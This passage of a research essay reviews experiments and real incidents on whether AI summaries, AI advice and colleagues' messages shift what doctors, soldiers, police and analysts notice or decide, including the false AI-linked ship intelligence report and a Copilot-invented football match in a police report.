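Summaries also influence what readers write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments but engaged less with the discussion, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary. If nurses' notes also became closer to the summaries they read, the next AI summary would draw on notes that echoed the last one, and "recovering well" could appear to come from two independent sources.

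### A search study with no clear result

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied people who need to find source documents, not just an answer. Thirty social scientists and social science students each carried out two searches of up to ten minutes, one with an AI summary of the top five results and one without. None of the four main measures differed significantly between the two searches. Workload averaged 23.7 out of 100 with the summary and 28.9 without it. Confidence in choosing which results to explore averaged 5.4 out of 7 with the summary and 5.1 without it. Participants opened an average of 3.8 results per search with the summary and 4.7 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

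With only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a small or moderate effect, so it is not evidence that summaries make no difference. Participants also had limited exposure to the summaries, because the page showed only the first four lines of each. They rarely opened the rest, and one participant did not notice the summary at all.

Before the trial, the researchers checked ten summaries written by the same model, GPT-4o mini. Five were fully correct, and two left out at least one of the five results. The trial did not measure whether participants overlooked a relevant document because the summary had omitted it, which is the outcome that matters most for an operator.

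### Emergency doctors and the triage note

In an emergency department, a triage nurse records the reason for a patient's visit before a doctor sees the patient. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) used these notes to study how a few words affect what doctors look for. They examined 108,019 visits to 104 American veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients were short of breath and had previously been diagnosed with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly.

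Shortness of breath can mean that heart failure has worsened or that the patient has a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. In 4.1% of visits, the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). Every patient had heart failure, so mentioning it mainly suggested that it was the cause of that day's symptoms.

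The researchers adjusted for age, medical history, fast pulse, low oxygen and other factors, and compared visits handled by the same doctor:

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, among those tested | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had a blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
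| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested for clots about a third less often when the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, and 15.5 minutes later when they did test. They were also more likely to order the test that fitted the nurse's explanation. This is a change in what the doctors looked for.

The last row shows that nearly the same share of patients received a clot diagnosis over the next month whether or not nurses had mentioned heart failure. If nurses had mentioned it because it really was the likelier cause, doctors would have been right to test those patients less for clots, but fewer of them should then have received a clot diagnosis. Ly and colleagues therefore infer that the doctors found the clots late in those patients.

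That inference is plausible but not certain. The 30-day figure is compatible with anything from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 more. At the lower end, clots would be about a fifth rarer among patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, which could justify some of the drop in testing. The difference in early diagnosis is also based on very few patients. Before adjustment, about two clots were diagnosed early in the roughly 4,400 visits where notes mentioned heart failure (0.05%). At the rate for the other visits, there would have been ten or eleven.

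The nurse may also have seen something missing from the data, such as swelling in both legs. Or the patient may have told both the nurse and the doctor, "It's my heart again", and the doctor could have been responding to that rather than to the note. Replying to critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agree that controlled experiments would be useful.

### Police officers and the dispatcher's message

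Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, put 306 serving police officers in a firearms simulator and randomly varied what a dispatcher told them. According to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, three groups of officers armed with laser guns heard different versions of a call about a possible trespasser, then responded to a video on a large screen.

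In one version of the scene, the man pulled out a mobile phone. According to Inlander's *Study*, a news report on the experiment, 62% of officers shot him when the dispatcher had said he might have a gun, compared with 6% when the dispatcher had said he appeared to be holding a phone.

Taylor assigned the messages at random, so differences between the officers or the scenes cannot easily explain the gap of 56 percentage points, by far the largest effect in any of these studies. But the gap is between officers who received a false warning and officers who received a correct description, so some of it may exist because the correct description prevented mistakes, not only because the false warning caused them.

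A shot also doesn't show what the officer saw. The officer might have mistaken the phone for a gun or fired before making out the object. Someone who has been told of a gun and has a fraction of a second to decide has reason to treat an unclear object as dangerous, so the officer may have weighed the evidence sensibly and gone wrong because the message was false.

Records of real calls show a similar but less certain pattern. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) quotes a 2021 study by Gillooly, which found that in calls about mental health and public assault, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a call as high priority if the dispatch centre had already done so. Some agreement is desirable, because a serious incident should seem serious both on the telephone and on arrival. The dispatch code influenced officers only to the extent that this agreement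 would disappear if a different call-taker had chosen a different code.

Triage notes and dispatchers' messages resemble situation summaries in length and purpose. But the people who write them work with the doctors and officers who read them, and may have seen or spoken to the patient or caller, so operators may weigh an AI-written summary differently.

### AI summaries in professional hands

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave eight physicians the records of eight patients with heart failure and 19 questions to answer about each patient. Each physician had only the record for about half the patients. For the rest, the physician also had an AI summary with references to the original notes.

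Physicians who had the summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their accuracy was about the same with the summary available (86.7%) as without it (88.1%). They did not finish significantly faster with it, although seven of the eight said the summaries would save them time.

This is good evidence that physicians will often stop at the summary when the record is one click away, but weaker evidence that stopping there is safe. The researchers built the summaries around a list of facts that matter in heart failure, and asked questions about the same subject. A physician who is asked for the patient's dry weight knows what to look for. An anomaly is dangerous because nobody asks about it, and the researchers did not plant one. The physicians also gave the summaries mixed ratings for bringing out ambiguous or inconsistent information, with 37.9% unfavourable.

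Summaries can also improve professional work. *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with three groups of physicians. Summarised and visualised information improved the quality of their case summaries and care plans for complex patients, but access to more clinical notes did not. So reading more of the raw record does not always help an operator understand the case better. But a physician could write a better care plan overall and still miss one odd entry.

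Other studies measure the quality of the summaries or clinicians' workload. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated AI-written one-line summaries above physicians' own without knowing which was which, but the study did not compare the decisions that followed. At Duke University, Gao and others ran a randomised trial, with 20 participants and 200 cases, of Scout, a tool that answers clinicians' questions about a record and cites its sources. Scout is meant to reduce the burden of searching and writing. Larger trials in working clinics have similar aims. The trial-listing site Syfrah describes one of a summary tool from the record supplier Epic, with usability after 90 days among its outcomes. Veeva lists another of Evidently, a tool meant to reduce the burden of documentation.

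Some evidence suggests that errors survive a clinician's review. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that senior physicians at a New York hospital system flagged more inaccuracies in notes that had started as AI drafts than in other notes. Researchers who deliberately plant errors have so far put them in explicit advice, as in a trial with 44 physicians that NEJM Clinician describes.

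Bono's phishing trial comes closest to what is needed, because analysts could examine the raw email and Bono knew which verdicts were wrong. The AI's verdicts also helped analysts, who correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails that the AI had called harmless, compared with 65% for analysts without AI. Each queue contained 19 such emails and one malicious email with a false "non-malicious" verdict. On these figures, each analyst raised about four fewer false alarms with the verdicts but missed about 0.3 more attacks. But Bono had told the analysts that such verdicts were right about 95% of the time, so agreeing with one was often sensible. A summary that describes an email without judging it might have had a different effect.

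### The missing experiment

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given clinicians, security analysts or intelligence analysts an AI-written summary, followed by raw data containing an anomaly that the summary left out, and then measured whether they noticed it. Each of the nearest studies lacks something:

| Study | What people read first | Readers | Assigned at random | What the researchers measured |
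|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | AI summary or reviews | Public | Yes | Opinion of a product |
| Xu and colleagues | Page with or without an AI summary | Public | Yes | Opinion of a health topic |
| Ly and colleagues | Nurse's note | Emergency doctors | No | Tests and diagnoses |
| Taylor | Dispatcher's message | Police officers | Yes | Decision to shoot |
| Verma and colleagues | AI summary alongside the record | Physicians | No, alternated | Answers to set questions |
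| Bono | AI verdict with a rationale | Security analysts | Yes | Malicious or not |

We can infer from these studies that an AI summary can shift the public's opinions, and that a short message from a colleague can probably change what professionals look for or do. The studies do not yet show that an AI summary makes a trained operator less likely to notice a contrary fact in the source. To conclude that, we would have to assume that professionals respond to AI text much as they do to a colleague's message. We would also have to assume that people whose overall opinion shifts also miss particular facts, but the shoppers who read a summary first still responded fully to the reviews.

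The size of the effect is also unknown, and it could differ between summaries that mention an anomaly and those that omit it. Suppose 60 of 100 nurses notice the sore calf when they read only the ward log. Another 100 read an AI summary first, and the summary mentions the calf for 80 of them. If 95% of those 80 notice it, and 30% of the other 20 find it in the log, the total is 76 plus 6, or 82. The summaries would have helped overall, but only six of the 20 nurses whose summary omitted the calf would have noticed it, instead of the 12 expected without a summary. Verma and colleagues' nearly unchanged accuracy could be the net result of similar gains and losses, so a trial needs to report results separately for summaries that mention the anomaly and those that omit it.

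## Do trained operators resist what a machine tells them?

In several experiments, soldiers and officer trainees discounted what a machine told them. These results are the best evidence against the worry that AI summaries mislead trained people, because a summary can do little harm to an operator who gives it little weight. Doctors have often been less resistant. But most of these experiments tested advice, and people may find a summary harder to resist.

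### Soldiers who preferred to hear it from an officer

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that supports military targeting and used it to test how military personnel decide whether to approve a strike. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

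In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume this bias without testing for it.

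This experiment is large and has the right kind of participants, but it compares responses to two sources without checking whether either source was right. Suppose participants had approved 70% of the strikes that officers presented and 60% of those the system presented, when the facts justified only 40%. They would have trusted the machine less than the officers, but still too much. To measure automation bias directly, researchers need to know when the machine is wrong.

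### Cadets who kept their own answers

An earlier survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), included that information. Participants looked at an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

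In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the survey group.

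Cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are sure of their own identification have less use for advice, but the groups still responded differently to advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers think military education and training with AI are a likely cause, but they could not test this. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people became more familiar with AI in that time.

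Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. This is good judgement, since the reliability of advice matters more than its source.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which they treat as a sign of algorithm aversion. These figures are doubtful because they may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which should have removed many rounds. But their total for the cadets is 516, close to the 524 or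 so that the design would have produced without that filter (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because a participant had to change an answer to count as following it.

### Labels that made no difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip a stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

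Some clips had on-screen boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others. Neither their presence nor their accuracy had a detectable effect on whether trainees made the right decision. The object in the stranger's hand did have an effect in three of the four analyses.

With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a real effect. In one analysis, the odds of a right decision with correct labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.3 times the average. Dobos and colleagues had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people trust what they can see for themselves over second-hand information.

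Doctors sometimes resist too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The doctors may have resisted too much and dismissed good advice, or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

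### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Other trials found much less resistance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

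Physicians whose ChatGPT recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 28 points in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone was exposed to the errors.

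No group in this trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing the help that correct advice would have given. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a no-AI baseline. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but wrong support made them significantly less accurate than they were without any. *AI Consilium* reports that Jabbour and colleagues also found that biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and that showing clinicians a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

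The difference between the soldiers' and doctors' results may be due more to how easily they could check the machine's output than to their profession. The cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, and the Australian trainees could look at the stranger's hands. A physician who reads a confident but wrong diagnosis has no such quick check.

### Can an operator refuse a description?

All this evidence might have little bearing on summaries. An officer who receives a recommendation to strike knows that there is a decision to make and can refuse. A summary such as "three men are loading weapons into a truck" instead gives the officer the facts on which to base the decision, so there is no proposal to reject. To doubt the description, the officer needs other information about the truck, and officers often read summaries because they have no other information.

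If this argument is right, an operator who resists bad recommendations could still reason carefully from a bad description to a bad decision. The ground commander in Uruzgan seems to have been in this position, because the account he was given left out the children but made no recommendation for him to question. The effects of dispatchers' messages and triage notes also support this argument, since those texts are mostly description.

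The best test so far comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own. Overall the tool helped, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians' response to wrong answers depended heavily on the passages:

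| | No passage seemed to support the AI | At least one passage seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong recommendation that seemed to have no support. When a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The passages were real text on the right subject, but they did not show that the recommended answer was correct.

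This evidence has two weaknesses. It rests on 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive passages at random. The physicians rated each passage after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have come to agree with that answer for another reason and then found the passage convincing.

The Israeli experiments may show the same thing. Participants gave the AI system less weight than an officer until they received more detail, and then the gap closed. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky see this as a benefit, because explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. They may well be right when the details are accurate. But if supporting details make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when those details are wrong, a summary full of plausible detail would be harder to resist than a one-line verdict.

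The Australian result counts against the argument. A labelled box around an object is a description rather than a recommendation, yet trainees seem to have ignored wrong labels as easily as the cadets rejected wrong advice. Seeing the scene itself on the screen probably protected them. This suggests a narrower argument, that a description is hard to resist when it replaces the evidence but easy to resist when the operator can also take in the evidence at a glance. Most situation summaries fall between these cases, because the evidence is available but takes longer to read.

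The two kinds of text also overlap. "Non-malicious", the false verdict in Bono's phishing trial, describes an email and also implies that the analyst should close the case. Even specialists disagree about how to classify the Vincennes incident. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the ship's correct identification of an airliner. In Fogarty's account, the crew identified the aircraft themselves, so they had correct readings to consult but no verdict from the machine to reject.

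### Does distrust protect against a bad description?

One could object that people who distrust a source will also doubt its descriptions. The Israeli participants refused the machine's recommendations and were also less willing to act on its information than on an officer's. A nurse who knows that the summariser makes mistakes could treat "recovering well" as unconfirmed.

That works for what a summary includes but not for what it omits. For the patient with the sore calf, suppose that one patient in ten at this stage has a complication (odds of 1 to 9), and that a reliable summary is four times as likely to read "recovering well" when there is no complication. A nurse who trusts the summary reaches odds of 1 to 36, or a little under 3%. A nurse who thinks the summary is worthless stays at 10%. The log entry about the calf, which the summary left out, might be nine times as likely for a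 patient with a complication, and a nurse who read it would go from 10% to 50%.

A nurse who distrusts the summary therefore avoids false reassurance but still doesn't know the missing fact. The nurse gets to 50% only by opening the log, so distrust protects against omissions only if it leads people to check the log. The evidence that it does is not encouraging, since the physicians in Verma and colleagues' study relied on the summary alone for most questions, though nobody had given them a reason to doubt it. An operator who distrusts every summary, however, has to read everything, so the summary saves no time.

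None of these experiments gave trained people the same error both as advice and as a description. An experiment could do this with the patient with the sore calf, giving some nurses the advice "no need to call the doctor tonight" and others the description "recovering well, wound clean, walking with a frame", with the log available to all of them. If the nurses who read the description missed the sore calf more often, the distinction between advice and description would matter in practice. If both groups missed it equally often, we could learn more about summaries from the Israeli and West Point results than we can now.

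### Expertise

Experience with the task helps operators resist wrong suggestions, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones, who still got more than half of these cases wrong.

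Experts also have less to gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. An early experiment at the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. A hospital might therefore find that its senior staff ignore a summariser that would occasionally help them, while its junior staff rely on it even though it sometimes misleads them.

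Knowing about AI is a separate kind of expertise. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The physicians in Pakistan, with their 20 hours of training, may have had about the level of knowledge at which people change their answers most often. However, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough.

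### Time pressure and workload

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect could come from either change. Following advice was also more reasonable in these rounds, because participants could no longer check it against what they saw.

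For operators, the effort of checking may matter more than time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI's output as it becomes harder to verify. A summary of a long patient record is hard to verify because the record's length is the reason for summarising it. The cadets had only one aircraft to look at, and the Australian trainees had only one stranger. None of the military experiments reproduced the workload of a busy shift, when several patients or alerts need attention at once.

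### Reliability and stakes

Wrong advice was common in most of these experiments. Half of the advice to cadets was wrong, as were half of the recommendations to one group of physicians in Pakistan and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the mammogram study. People have good reason to doubt a machine that often contradicts what they see. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Dratsch and colleagues made use of this by starting with ten correct suggestions. As AI summaries improve, operators will probably resist the remaining errors less. The lung pathology trial is a partial exception, because its AI was wrong only about 2% of the time and following it seldom led doctors into error.

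Higher stakes seem to make military personnel more cautious. The Israeli result on collateral damage suggests this, as does a 2023 survey of senior American officers in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise and when humans kept some control. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically, but the survey measured the officers' attitudes rather than their behavior in combat.

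But in the Israeli experiments, distrusting the machine meant holding fire. A cautious officer would have made the same choice as a sceptical one, so some of the apparent aversion may have been reluctance to kill people based on a machine's output. In the nurse's case, the summary is reassuring and the easy response is to do nothing. Someone who doubts it must then act, by waking a doctor or ordering a test. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure this kind of error, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

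## Has AI-generated text already misled people in real operations?

Researchers planted the errors in most of those experiments, so they knew what each operator should have caught. After a mistake in a real operation, outsiders have to work that out, often from leaks. Legislators have taken up three recent cases: a false American intelligence report about a Chinese ship, a British police force's advice about football fans, and a missile strike on a school in Iran. People have blamed AI for part of what went wrong in all three, but the amount of evidence differs greatly between cases.

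### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

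Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials checked what the report was based on, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

All of this rests on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a long passage of CNN's text, which gives the number of sources for several of the claims:

| Claim | Basis |
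|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), so the claim in the last row of the table, that nothing in the report was true, rests on one person's word. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command had not immediately responded either. Four people described the same episode, which is fairly good evidence that something of the kind happened.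 If all four heard about it in the same briefing, however, they would count as one source.

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, in which the chatbot "made up a conclusion". The passage from CNN is more cautious and says only that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". If, for example, the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which ordinary factories use and a nuclear programme might also need, a chatbot that called them "components of a nuclear weapons programme" would have misread a real entry rather than invented one. Anyone who opened the manifest would catch an invented cargo at once, but only someone who knows about pumps would catch the misreading.

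### Did expectation play a part?

CNN's account clearly describes the first step, from source material to summary. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive, and officials discovered the role of AI only when they examined the report. If the commanders did not know that a chatbot was involved, automation bias can't explain why they believed the report, because they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. The analyst, who did know, may well have trusted the chatbot too much.

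The commanders evidently came to expect nuclear components on board, so their preparations are evidence for the second link. But none of CNN's sources describes anyone misreading later evidence, such as a photograph of the ship or a new intercept, because of that expectation. The officials who rechecked the underlying intelligence presumably knew what the report alleged, and they still found the mistake. The simplest explanation is that people believed a false report. Like the ground commander in Uruzgan, they could have been mistaken without misperceiving anything.

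The analyst's expectations may have had an effect earlier, through the wording of the question. An analyst working in the middle of a war might easily ask "Could this cargo be for a nuclear weapons programme?" rather than "What is this ship carrying?", and the two questions invite different answers. The AI's answer would then have repeated the analyst's own suspicion as if it were a finding. CNN's sources describe the subject of the query but not its wording, which the chat record could show if investigators obtained it.

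Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the incident, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter cites the public report and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", but it adds no new evidence. IANS notes that the senators' material does not independently establish what happened.

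An inspector general could also find out why officials looked again. If someone must trace the intelligence back to its origin before every boarding, the safeguard worked as designed, though very late. If officials checked only because one of them happened to have a doubt, the next false report may get through. CNN's sources described comparable earlier errors. Military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

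### The football match that never happened

The evidence is much better in the British case, because an official with access to the documents has published his findings. On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv at home. Three weeks earlier, the city's safety advisory group for public events had recommended that the club sell no tickets to visiting fans, after West Midlands Police told the group that the force preferred this option.

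Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined that advice in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. His team received about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and reviewed recordings of the key meetings. His preliminary view, given in a letter to the home secretary dated 14 January 2026, was that confirmation bias about the fans' behaviour had "played a part" in how the force reached its preferred option and how strongly it argued for that option. He warned that his views might change.

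At first the force did not want a ban, and Cooke found that its early plans reflected a genuine desire to accommodate the visitors. On 1 October an officer held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. The force changed its position after that call and after reading official Dutch reports. Nobody recorded the call, and the British officer disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. It is therefore impossible to establish exactly what the Dutch said, or to check the email's summary against the notes.

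According to Cooke's letter, the force obtained information about other Maccabi matches but apparently spoke to no foreign police except the Dutch. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that Maccabi had played more recently in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, and that those matches had gone more peacefully (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In summarising Cooke's finding, she also said that the force had sought only evidence that supported a ban. Her claim is stronger than Cooke's because it leaves out the information the force obtained about other matches.

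The force sent the advisory group a written report on 24 October, and Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in it. These are five of them:

| The force's written report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200, and the force's own records had about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw innocent people into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
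| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | A Dutch report mentions one alleged assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |
| Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |

The figure of 5,000 may show how such an error arises. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in their briefing, but were referring to a match in Paris involving Israel's national team. The number was then repeated without that context.

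Seven of the eight errors make the disorder look worse or the fans more threatening. If careless errors were equally likely to point either way, the chance of all seven pointing this way would be 1 in 128. That figure overstates the evidence, because Cooke chose which errors to list and some probably share a source. Still, the pattern fits officers checking claims that suited their case less carefully than claims that didn't. It also fits officers exaggerating to win an argument, though Cooke found no sign of malign intent by individual officers.

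The eighth error is the fictitious match against West Ham. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told both Cooke and a committee of MPs that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Steerpike, a columnist at the Spectator, reports that Guildford then apologised to MPs and admitted that the match had come from Copilot. A named official has therefore confirmed the source of this error on the record, which has not happened in the case of the ship.

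### Did Copilot feed the bias?

The dates make it unlikely that Copilot created the expectation. The force had turned against admitting the fans after its contact with the Dutch, and the advisory group made its recommendation on 16 October. The force's oral briefing that day did not include the West Ham match, which appeared in the written report eight days later. Cooke thinks the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, but he gives no date for the Copilot search. If the search took place while officers were compiling the written report, it came too late to affect the recommendation.

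The false West Ham match could still have affected what happened next, but deleting the sentence about it seems very unlikely to have changed the outcome. The group's chair planned to rely on the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the sentence went to people who could have reversed their advice. They did not, and the game took place without the visiting fans. But the sentence that Cooke quotes gives only an opponent, a competition and a date, with no mention of violence, and the group had also heard about the risk of large protests.

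In this case the order seems partly reversed. Officers formed a view, someone used an AI tool while gathering material to support it, and the tool's output went into a document that argued for the view. Confirmation bias could explain why nobody looked up the match, but the sentence may also have simply looked ordinary. In the experiment with written radiology reports, most physicians failed to mark a plausible sentence that did not belong there, even though they were not arguing for a view.

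Poor procedure also contributed. Some of the material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence staff, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. The report then became a source itself, and one officer told inspectors that the force took its main media messages from it.

Acting chief constable Scott Green later accepted the findings in full, and the force suspended its use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. The suspension may prevent another invented match, but it would probably not have prevented the other seven errors, which Cooke does not attribute to AI.

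### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The military has investigated but has not published its findings. An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the results in July. The Pentagon still had not released its review in September, and no official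 findings appear to have come out since. Public information about the cause comes from journalists and their sources.

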